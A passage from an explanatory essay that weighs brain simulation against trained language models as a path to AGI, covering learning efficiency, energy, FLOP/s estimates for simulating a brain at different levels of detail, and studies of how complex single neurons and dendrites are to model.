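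Even so, these models have reached a high level of ability without any simulation of voltages or ion currents, which is strong evidence that many intellectual tasks don't require it. It is weaker evidence that training is the cheapest route, because nobody has put comparable money and effort into the alternatives. The success of one route also doesn't show that the others would fail. ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, so the remaining progress toward AGI may require something different.

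The models also learn indirectly from human brains. Donoso points out that text and speech are products of brain activity, so a model trained on them learns from the outward results of human thought. Donoso thinks this explains some of the models' weaknesses, such as poor planning in unfamiliar situations, and proposes adding brain recordings to the training data. Astra's results on unfamiliar games make this explanation less convincing for planning. Even if Donoso is right, the proposal uses brain activity as training data and doesn't require simulating the cells that produced it.

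### Learning from less data

A child learns to talk from far less language than a model needs. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most about 30–40 million words by age three, while developers routinely train models on trillions. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a small model scored 74% on a grammar test where guessing gives about 50%. The model had processed the equivalent of about 230 billion words, more than 2,000 times what a child encounters by age 13.

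Frank also found that children get better at learning words as they grow, while language models don't. In Frank's model, the log-odds that a child of age t says a particular word are

ξ + κ·log(t/a₀) + log(H) − δ

where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, δ is the difficulty of the word, H is a constant for the child's waking hours, and a₀ is a reference age. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and a larger κ means that later hours count for more. Data on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese gave average values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550 (2^10.6), compared with 2 if κ were 1. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and a comparable measure came out at around 1.

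Word counts may exaggerate the difference. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) points out that people meet language in a rich context, whereas a model gets only text. *Baby Scale* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. Models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but did worse on meaning and knowledge of the world, which a child can also learn by looking and touching. A child's brain also starts with evolved structure, while a language model usually starts with random weights.

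A model that needed a vast amount of training can still learn some new tasks quickly afterwards. On 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. The games are small and predictable, so this doesn't show that Astra would learn a new job as quickly as a person.

Frank's result is still a good reason to look for better learning methods, but a weaker reason to simulate cells. Frank suggests children's learning speeds up because their memory and processing mature, and because they use the language they already know to learn more. An engineer might be able to reproduce either effect without modelling ion channels.

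### Learning after deployment

A person keeps learning at work, but developers usually stop updating a model's weights before they release it. The model can use the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at one time, but doing so doesn't normally change its weights. Overmann considers continuous learning one of the main abilities that brains have and current AI lacks.

Developers partly make up for this with notes. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search its earlier work. How a model keeps information can greatly affect its performance. With the same weights, Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its visible notes, and 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations.

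Notes are a better substitute for remembering facts than for gaining skill. An engineer who has spent a year on a project works faster because of both practice and records. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that success on its tests doesn't mean a model can replace an experienced employee, because the tests compare models with people who are new to a task, and most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project.

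Developers can retrain a model on new material, but this risks damaging what it learned before. Methods such as elastic weight consolidation reduce the damage but haven't made continual learning routine. Simulating neurons doesn't currently solve the problem, because the long-term learning rules a simulation would use are so uncertain.

### Energy

Overmann contrasts the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with computer clusters for language models, which need megawatts. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,150 kilowatt-hours in its first 18 years. A one-megawatt cluster uses that much in just over three hours.

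ARC Prize made a similar comparison for its games. Electricity equal to the energy a person's brain uses would cost about 0.067 cents per game, while the full test on which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817. That price covers much more than electricity, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in energy use. People also cost more than the energy their brains use, since ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

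Developers can copy trained weights, which spreads the energy used in training over millions of users, whereas every person learns separately. The total bill is already low for some work, such as the biology toolkit, where Claude Opus 4.7 cost $251, far less than an engineer earns in two weeks. These savings don't make the machine as energy-efficient as a brain, and they matter less for a robot that has to carry its own power supply.

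To address the energy problem, Overmann proposes a network that represents information as small sets of active neurons and learns by switching connections on instead of adjusting weights. Memory chips could do much of the computing where they store the data, although this hardware is still hypothetical. Overmann borrows these principles from the brain but argues that copying cellular detail is not enough. A biophysical simulation on conventional chips would also fail to match the brain's low power use, because the computer would have to calculate every ion current that a living neuron produces physically.

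## How the computing cost grows with biological detail

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much biological detail the model includes. Researchers usually measure it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

### The equations

The leaky integrate-and-fire model consists of one equation and one rule:

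C·dV/dt = −g_L·(V − E_L) + I

if V ≥ V_th, record a spike and set V to V_reset

V is the voltage across the membrane and t is time. C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. g_L is the leak conductance, which measures how easily current leaks through the membrane, and E_L is the resting voltage, towards which the leak pulls the cell. I is the input current, V_th is the threshold and V_reset is the voltage just after a spike.

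The computer works out how fast V is changing, changes V by that rate multiplied by a short time step, and repeats. Suppose a cell rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −50, C/g_L is 20 milliseconds, and a steady input would bring the cell to −40 millivolts if it couldn't fire. With steps of 1 millisecond, V covers a twentieth of the remaining distance to −40 each time and crosses the threshold on the 22nd step, which matches the exact answer of 22 milliseconds. With steps of 5 milliseconds, it crosses on the fourth step, so the spike comes 2 milliseconds early. An error that size can matter because Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the order of spikes less than 5 milliseconds apart.

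The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the currents that produce the spike:

C·dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³·h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L)

dm/dt = α_m·(1 − m) − β_m·m

dh/dt = α_h·(1 − h) − β_h·h

dn/dt = α_n·(1 − n) − β_n·n

Here g_Na and g_K are the conductances the membrane would have if all its sodium or potassium channels were open, and E_Na and E_K are the voltages at which the net flow of each ion stops. The variables m, h and n are the fractions of m, h and n gates that are open. A sodium channel behaves as if it had three m gates and one h gate, and it conducts only when all four are open, so m³·h is the fraction of sodium channels that conduct. A potassium channel behaves as if it had four n gates. Each α is the rate at which closed gates open, and each β is the rate at which open gates close.

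These equations produce a spike without a threshold rule. When an input raises V, the m gates open quickly and sodium flows in, which raises V further and opens more m gates. The h and n gates respond more slowly. As the h gates close, sodium stops entering, and as the n gates open, potassium flows out, so V falls again.

The rates depend on voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted them to the giant axon of a squid. If v is the voltage in millivolts above rest, the rates per millisecond are

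α_m = 0.1·(25 − v) / (exp((25 − v)/10) − 1),  β_m = 4·exp(−v/18)

α_h = 0.07·exp(−v/20),  β_h = 1 / (exp((30 − v)/10) + 1)

α_n = 0.01·(10 − v) / (exp((10 − v)/10) − 1),  β_n = 0.125·exp(−v/80)

The computer must evaluate all six at every step, and the steps must be short because ion channels can open in about 0.1 milliseconds.

A compartment model repeats the calculation for each segment of the cell and adds the current from neighbouring segments. For segment k, that extra current is

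Σ g_kj·(V_j − V_k)

where the sum covers every neighbour j and g_kj is the conductance between the two segments. To a first approximation, a neuron with 10,000 compartments costs 10,000 times as much as a neuron with one.

### Counting the operations

Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the operations needed to simulate each of eleven neuron models for one millisecond. With a step of 1 millisecond, the leaky integrate-and-fire update reduces to V ← V + I + a − b·V, where a and b combine the constants and I is in suitable units. This takes one multiplication, three additions or subtractions, and a comparison with the threshold. A Hodgkin–Huxley step takes about 120 operations, half of them for its six exponentials, which Izhikevich assumed take ten operations each.

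| Model | Time step (ms) | Operations per step | Operations per ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Izhikevich | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 0.25 | 18 | 72 |
| Morris–Lecar | 0.1 | 60 | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 | 120 | 1,200 |

Izhikevich's own model is

dV/dt = 0.04·V² + 5·V + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a·(b·V − u)

where u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. When V reaches 30 millivolts, the model resets it to c and adds d to u. By changing only a, b, c and d, Izhikevich could reproduce 20 firing behaviours of real neurons, such as bursts of spikes and a spike that follows the end of an inhibitory input. The leaky integrate-and-fire model can show only a few of them, and Izhikevich called it one of the worst models to use in simulations. On these figures, a modeller could have nearly all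 the variety of the Hodgkin–Huxley model for about a hundredth of the cost.

Later comparisons dispute this. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out the time step each model needs for accurate solutions. They agreed that the leaky integrate-and-fire model needs the least computation, but found that the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models need about the same amount. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, found that the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs little computation and the Izhikevich model needs the most. They also argue that operation counts poorly predict the computing resources a simulation actually uses.

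So the saving from Izhikevich's model may be small or absent when spike times have to be accurate. The dispute matters less for a whole brain, because all these counts are for a neuron without dendrites or synapses. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses, each receives one spike a second, and each spike requires a single addition, simulating the synapses takes 10,000 operations a second, compared with 4,000 for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron itself.

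### Estimates for a whole human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time by multiplying the number of parts, the operations per part per time step, and the number of time steps per second. They give the results as powers of ten, where 10^15 means a one followed by 15 zeros.

| Level of detail | Parts | Operations per part | Steps per second | Product | Published total (FLOP/s) |
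|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^16 variables (10^15 compartments × 10) | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| Metabolites added | 10^18 variables (10^16 compartments × 100) | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

Two of the published totals don't match their inputs. The spiking network should come to 10^19. The electrophysiology row is ambiguous because it lists 10^3 operations "per ms per compartment" alongside a rate of 10^4 steps per second. The total is 10^21 if the operations are counted per millisecond, the published 10^22 if they are counted per step for each compartment, and 10^23 if they are counted per step for each variable, as in the metabolite row. Sandberg and Bostrom call the estimates debatable and think a factor of ten hardly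 matters, since it changes their forecasts by only about five years. A factor of ten is also small compared with the full range of their estimates, which reaches 10^43 for a model of individual molecules.

Zanichelli and colleagues used two reference models in 2025. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. For a mouse, these need between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. Scaling them to 86 billion neurons gives:

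- 0.3 million × 86 billion = 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 4 million × 86 billion = 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- 15 kilobytes × 86 billion = 1.3 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes)
- 30 kilobytes × 86 billion = 2.6 petabytes

These results assume that a human neuron takes as much computation to simulate as a mouse neuron. Uncertainty about the number of human neurons changes them by less than a third, but the number of synapses per neuron could change them more. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a comparison in which primate neurons received two to five times fewer inputs than mouse neurons.

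### Why the estimates differ

The higher 2025 figure is about 30,000 times lower than the 2008 figure for electrophysiology, although both models calculate ion currents. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments per neuron, which is 10,000 in the 2008 estimate and five in the 2025 model, a factor of 2,000. The 2008 estimate also uses 10 million FLOP/s per compartment instead of about 0.8 million, a factor of 12.5, and 100 billion neurons instead of 86 billion, a factor of 1.16. Multiplied together, these factors give about 29,000. Most of the factor of 12.5 disappears if the ambiguous 10^3 operations are per millisecond.

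Zanichelli and colleagues chose five compartments as an illustration, and they warn that a highly detailed model could need hundreds or more. The number could be well over 10,000. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019), the neuroscientist says that compartments in older models were typically tens of micrometres long, but researchers can now divide a cell into a three-dimensional mesh with a resolution of about 100 nanometres. A cube 10 micrometres wide contains a million cubes 100 nanometres wide.

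Synapses account for much of the gap between the two spiking estimates, 10^18 and 2.6 × 10^16. Sandberg and Bostrom update each of 10,000 synapses per neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, so a synapse that receives one spike a second is updated once instead of a thousand times. Zanichelli and colleagues don't specify which method their mouse figures assume, but they are too low for constant updating. Even one operation every 0.1 milliseconds for each of a neuron's 4,000 synapses would take 40 million FLOP/s, ten times their higher figure.

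It helps much less to make the neurons themselves event-driven. Suppose there are N neurons with p synapses each, they fire F times a second, and the time step is dt. If the computer updates neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrive, the cost per simulated second is

c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p

where c_U is the cost of updating a neuron and c_P is the cost of delivering a spike to a synapse. With 100 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each, one spike a second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, there are 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 deliveries. Each neuron receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so waiting for spikes would not reduce the number of neuron updates. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons also change continuously between spikes, which makes them hard to simulate in this way. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore keep their five-compartment neurons on a fixed time step even when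 the synapses are event-driven.

### Memory and communication

The memory estimates are much closer together than the processing estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom put the spiking network at 8 petabytes and electrophysiology at 10, while the 2025 figures give 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. In 2025 the largest GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, had 288 gigabytes of memory each, so just holding the state of the scaled-up human model would take between 4,500 and 9,000 of them.

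Getting data to the processors is harder than doing the arithmetic, so they spend much of their time waiting. To deliver a spike, a computer has to find the synapse's strength, delay and target neuron in memory, often at an unpredictable address, and may then do only one addition. If the target neuron is on another chip, the spike also has to travel there in time for the next round of updates.

In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses. They used chips that place fast memory beside each processing core. On four chips the model ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record, and updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time. On eight chips the speed fell to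 15.6 times real time at best. The extra chips added computing power, but the model needed so little computation that keeping the data close together mattered more.

The imbalance has grown because peak processing speed has risen about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for the speed of connections between chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Over 20 years, these rates multiply processing speed by 59,000, memory speed by 110 and connection speed by 29. A FLOP/s estimate is therefore a lower limit on the hardware a simulation needs, and a machine with enough FLOP/s may still run the simulation far slower than real time.

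### Matching the brain without simulating it

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of evidence:

- the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance
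- the cost of artificial systems that do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, scaled up to the whole
- the physical limit on how much computing the brain's energy supply could support
- the amount of communication within the brain

Carlsmith relied most on the first method and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and saw a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

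Carlsmith's figure is for a machine that does the same tasks as a brain, whereas a simulation has to reproduce the brain's internal activity at some level of detail. The most efficient way to do those tasks might look nothing like a brain, just as a single line of code could replace the eye-position network. The figure also leaves out the effort of finding the software, which could be very large, and assumes that memory and communication don't limit performance.

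The estimate depends on the judgement that much of the brain's chemistry adds little to the computing power needed to match its performance. De Schutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, told Open Philanthropy that nobody can yet set a limit on how much detail might matter. De Schutter thought simplifying before understanding the mechanisms was dangerous, but treated building AI as a separate question, because an AI system could probably have very little to do with how the brain works.

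### A comparison with language models

Leading AI companies seldom publish how much computing their models use, but the arithmetic of a language model gives a rough idea. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight it uses. A model that uses a trillion weights per token and produces 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10^14 FLOP/s. (This leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which add more as the text gets longer.)

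Training takes far more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, at over 10^20 FLOP/s. A training run that used the cluster for 100 days at 40% of that speed would take about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Current runs may be larger, but this figure is a useful yardstick. The table shows how long each system could run in real time on the same number of operations.

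| System | FLOP/s | Running time for 3.5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a trillion weights in use | 10^14 | 110,000 years |
| Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a brain | 10^15 | 11,000 years |
| Human brain, point neurons (2025 figure, scaled up) | 2.6 × 10^16 | 420 years |
| Human brain, five compartments (2025 figure, scaled up) | 3.4 × 10^17 | 32 years |
| Human brain, spiking network (2008) | 10^18 | 11 years |
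| Human brain, electrophysiology (2008) | 10^22 | 10 hours |
| Human brain, metabolites added (2008) | 10^25 | 35 seconds |

A simulation that starts as a newborn brain would also need time to learn. Eighteen years at 10^18 FLOP/s takes 5.7 × 10^26 operations, less than twice the training run. On arithmetic alone, a simulation with point neurons is not obviously more expensive than training a language model. At 10^22 FLOP/s, the same eighteen years would take as many operations as about 16,000 training runs.

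Even the simulated childhood that needs less computing would be much harder to run than the table suggests. The 2025 models leave out the long-term plasticity that learning needs, and adding it would require more computing. The simulation also couldn't process experiences in parallel, the way a training run processes many pieces of text at once, because a brain's experiences have to come in order. To fit 18 years into 100 days, it would have to run 66 times faster than real time. The record is 22.7 times faster, for a network about a million times smaller than a human brain, and adding chips made that simulation slower. A team with a scan of an adult brain could skip the childhood.

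### What high cost proves

High cost alone is a weak objection to simulation, because computing gets cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At those rates, if a computer can run a spiking network model today, one of the same price could run an electrophysiological model in 15 to 26 years. They expected a million-dollar computer to run a spiking model of the human brain between 2019 and 2042, and an electrophysiological one between 2033 and 2068.

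The earliest of those dates was too optimistic. By Carlsmith's figures, a GPU capable of about 10^14 FLOP/s cost around $10,000 in 2020, so a million dollars bought about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the spiking model requires. But a delay of a decade or two would not rule out simulation, and a government or large company could spend far more than a million dollars.

Critics have a better argument when they compare simulation with other ways of doing the same tasks. If hardware prices fall by a factor of 10,000, a team could afford to simulate ion channels throughout the brain, but its rivals could use the same savings to train larger models or try thousands more designs. One simulated day at 10^22 FLOP/s would still take as many operations as two and a half of the training runs described above, and a team that needs a hundred attempts to get the learning rules right has to pay for each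 one.

Specialised hardware could change this ratio. Neuromorphic chips, which process spikes as they arrive and keep memory close to the circuits that use it, suit spiking networks better than today's language models. One of the largest neuromorphic systems, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but nearly 800 would be needed for 100 trillion synapses. Neuromorphic chips help less with detailed compartment models, because the currents in those models have to be calculated even when no spikes arrive.

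No brain simulation can yet write software or prove theorems, so nobody can measure how much computation one would need to do the work of a language model. If trained models stopped improving short of AGI, a simulation that did reach it would be worth having even if it needed much more computation. For now, the argument that simulation takes too much computation depends heavily on the level of detail. If five compartments per neuron are enough, running the model would take less arithmetic than many people assume, and the main obstacles would be data, learning rules and communication between chips. If each neuron needs 10,000 compartments, simulation would take a very large amount of computation to produce abilities that trained networks already have.

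## How much of a neuron's detail matters to what it computes

The number of compartments a model neuron needs depends on how much of a real neuron's internal activity affects the spikes it sends and how it learns. If a simple unit can spike and learn in the same way, a modeller can safely leave out most of the biology. Otherwise, a network of simple units might lack something that brains rely on.

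### Fitting an artificial network to one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. They started with a compartment model of a large pyramidal cell, one of the main excitatory cell types, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model had 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment and 1,278 inputs, half excitatory and half inhibitory. They fed random spikes into these inputs in six-second runs and recorded the model's voltage and output. Then they trained networks to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

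They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a network assigns a higher chance of a spike to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random one in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Neuron model | Network that gave a good fit | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
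| Full layer 5 cell | Seven layers of 128 units | 0.9911 |

The 2021 journal version gives a range of five to eight layers for the full cell. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

NMDA receptors account for most of the difference between the second and third rows. An ordinary excitatory receptor opens whenever neurotransmitter reaches it, and in this model its current fades in about 3 milliseconds. An NMDA receptor passes much current only if the voltage around it is already raised, and its current lasts about 70 milliseconds. Neighbouring inputs can therefore have a combined effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects, and the result depends on where and when they arrive. Without these receptors, inputs to the farthest dendrites hardly helped predict the cell's spikes.

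Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because they tried only two types of network and a smaller one might do as well. The fit is less exact than an AUC of 0.991 suggests, because spikes are rare. A cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would add about two false spikes for every real one.

### Human and rat neurons

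A rat's neuron may be simpler than a person's. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, kept the artificial network fixed at three layers and measured how badly it imitated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, all of them computer models. They converted the AUC into an index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000·(1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when the AUC is 0.9, so a higher score means the cell is harder to imitate. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. Total dendrite area was the best single predictor of the score, explaining 74% of the variation. When the team gave every cell rat-like synapses, the difference between the species shrank but did not disappear.

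Those averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, both higher than the 0.991 that Beniaguev and colleagues accepted as a good fit, although the cells and inputs were different. So a fairly small network predicted even the human cells well, and the index magnifies the remaining errors. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, adds that the models left out some ion channels because nobody has the data for human dendrites, and that a different test network would give different scores.

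*What can a neuron compute*, a preprint from June 2026, describes a way to adjust the strengths and positions of a model neuron's synapses until the cell performs a chosen task. A detailed model of a single layer 5 cell learned to classify images and sounds much more accurately than point neurons did. It also solved 10-bit parity, the task of reporting whether an odd number of ten inputs are on.

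A single threshold unit can't solve parity even for two inputs. To fire when exactly one input is on, it would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and to stay silent when both are off it would need b ≤ 0. Adding the first two gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the unit must also wrongly fire when both inputs are on.

A real neuron might therefore do work that takes several artificial units, though not many. Eleven threshold units can compute 10-bit parity. Ten of them detect "at least one input on", "at least two" and so on, and the last alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. The preprint shows what a cell could do if its synapses were set correctly, but leaves open whether living neurons do anything similar.

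### The same neuron with 8,000 parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the seven-layer network was so large because it was badly suited to the job. It is a convolutional network, which has no memory and recalculates everything from a window of recent inputs at each millisecond. A neuron carries its state forward. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron does this too, in four steps:

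1. Each input spike leaves a trace that fades, like a synaptic current.
2. A small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the neuron's current memories and proposes a change Δm to each memory.
3. Each memory m fades a little and takes in the proposed change: m ← κ·m + (1 − κ)·λ·Δm, where λ sets the size of the changes and κ = exp(−Δt/τ).
4. A weighted sum of the memories gives the voltage and the probability of a spike.

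The time constant τ determines how long a memory lasts. With a τ of 25 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, κ is 0.96, so a memory loses about 4% of its value at each step. Training sets τ separately for each memory.

Spieler and colleagues tested the ELM neuron on the data Beniaguev's team had released. They compared how many trainable parameters different models needed to reach an AUC of 0.991.

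| Model | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, an older general-purpose network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,000 |

The Branch-ELM neuron first adds up inputs that lie near one another on the dendrites, then feeds only the branch totals to the small network. A version with 5,329 parameters still passed the test. Grouping inputs without regard to their position made the predictions worse. So the position of a synapse matters in this cell, but simply adding the inputs within a branch is nearly enough.

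The ELM neuron still needed between 10 and 20 memories, and removing its hidden layer made it much less accurate. A point neuron with a single voltage is therefore too simple to pass this test. However, about 20 memories and a fading trace for each input can replace the thousands of coupled equations that the original simulation solves.

This would greatly change how much computation it takes to simulate a brain. At about two operations per parameter per millisecond, a Branch-ELM neuron needs 16 million FLOP/s, and 86 billion of them would need about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking network and about 7,000 times less than their estimate for electrophysiology. The convolutional version would need about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. These figures assume 1,278 inputs per cell and leave out learning, so a working brain model would need more computation.

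All these networks imitate a simulated neuron, which is only an approximation of a real one. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) reports that, for several types of inhibitory neuron, its artificial networks matched the detailed simulations more closely than the simulations matched recordings from real cells, on every measure except missed firing. Modellers who want a more faithful neuron may therefore gain more from better data than from computing the existing equations more exactly.

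### Predicting spikes and preserving a function

A model of a neuron may not need to predict every spike, because the rest of the brain may depend on only part of the cell's output. In the eye-position circuit, the muscles respond to a weighted sum over many cells. If 100 cells contribute equally and each has an independent error of 10%, the error in their average is only about 1%. Models that get many individual spikes wrong could therefore replace all the cells and still hold the eyes steady. Errors shared by all the cells would not cancel, though, so the models would still have to get the average response right.

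How complicated a neuron seems can depend on which feature of its output a model has to match. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 study by Poirazi and Mel, who matched a pyramidal cell's average firing rate with a network of just two layers. Average rates are enough for some tasks, but parts of the auditory system compare the arrival times of sounds at the two ears, and a model of them that got the spike times wrong would fail.

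Spike prediction is a strict test of accuracy, but using random inputs may make it too easy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann* (2019), the Stanford neuroscientist points out that inputs in a living brain often arrive close together on the same dendrite, which triggers the effects that are hard to model, and that random inputs do this less often. Nobody can record everything that reaches a neuron in a living animal, so nobody knows how much harder it would be to predict spikes from natural inputs. Druckmann thought that a network with ten layers per neuron might be manageable, that 500 layers per neuron would be a serious problem, and that the true number was unknown.

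### Dendrites in living animals

New imaging methods have started to show what dendrites do in practice. *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* (Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, 2026) simultaneously measured the voltage in the cell body and several dendrites of individual neurons in layer 2/3 of the mouse cortex. The voltages mostly rose and fell together. In awake mice, a single branch produced a brief event of its own about three times a minute, and none of the recorded events triggered a spike in the cell body. The paper concludes that the upper dendrites of these cells work largely as a single electrical compartment.

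Attila Losonczy's team found that dendrites in the hippocampus act more independently of the cell body (Mesa, 2026, *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*). The team recorded from mice looking for water in a virtual environment. When the researchers moved the reward, some dendrites kept responding to the old location after the cell body's response had changed. In a new environment, the dendrites farthest from the cell body responded to the new locations first, and the cell body followed. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved, cautions that these hippocampal cells are so heavily interconnected that the dendrites might be picking up activity from the surrounding network instead of computing independently.

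The two studies may not conflict. They looked at different cells, and Wong-Campos and colleagues used mice that were anaesthetised or sitting quietly, while Losonczy's mice were learning. Wong-Campos and colleagues also found that a neuron's recent firing affects how far its spikes travel back into the dendrites, which they think may help control plasticity. Dendrites may matter more for what a cell learns than for its next spike, which would fit both studies. If so, a model could predict spikes well but still learn the wrong things.

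### Putting dendrites and spikes into AI

If biological detail is useful for intelligence in general, adding some of it to artificial networks should improve them. The ELM neuron did well for its size on Pathfinder-X, a task in which a network reads the roughly 16,000 pixels of a picture one at a time and decides whether a path connects two dots. It scored 77% with about 100,000 parameters, while a standard transformer failed to learn the task. However, Mega, a network designed for long sequences, scored 98% with about 600,000 parameters and no model of a neuron. On another task, adding two spoken digits, the ELM neuron beat an LSTM with five times as many parameters.

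Spieler and colleagues suggested that layered networks of these neurons might catch up with models such as Mega, but left this to future work. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) studies such networks.

*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) applies the layout of dendrites to artificial networks. Each artificial dendrite receives only some of the inputs, and each cell body receives input only from its own dendrites. According to Chavlis, in *Dendrites as nature's blueprint for a more efficient AI*, these networks classified images at least as accurately as conventional networks, with fewer parameters. Restricting the connections can greatly reduce the number of weights. Connecting all 784 pixels of a small image to 512 units takes about 401,000 weights, whereas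 512 dendrites that each receive 16 pixels need only 8,192. This saving comes from the wiring pattern, so it doesn't require simulating ion channels.

Spikes have been used in much larger models. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, two language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They reported that the smaller one performed about as well as comparable open models and began replying to an input of 4 million tokens over 100 times faster than a standard transformer. Most of that speedup came from a form of attention that needs less computation. The spikes made about 69% of the signals zero, which saves energy only on hardware that can skip them. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) still list combining spikes with large general-purpose models among the field's main unsolved problems.

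The features these systems borrow from the brain are simple, such as fading memories, limited wiring and sparse signals. Ion channels may yet prove useful too. Machine Learning for Science (2025) describes Jaxley, software that can train biophysically detailed models to perform cognitive tasks, so researchers can now test directly whether the extra detail helps. To show that it does, a detailed network would have to beat a simpler one that used the same amount of computation, because any network can improve by getting bigger.

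### What neuroscientists expect

Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thinks integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (2019) records that he spent much of his doctoral work on the idea that dendrites are the key difference between brains and artificial networks. He eventually concluded that a handful of artificial neurons could replace each biological one. He thinks it matters that spikes happen at particular moments, but that exactly how the cell produces them does not.

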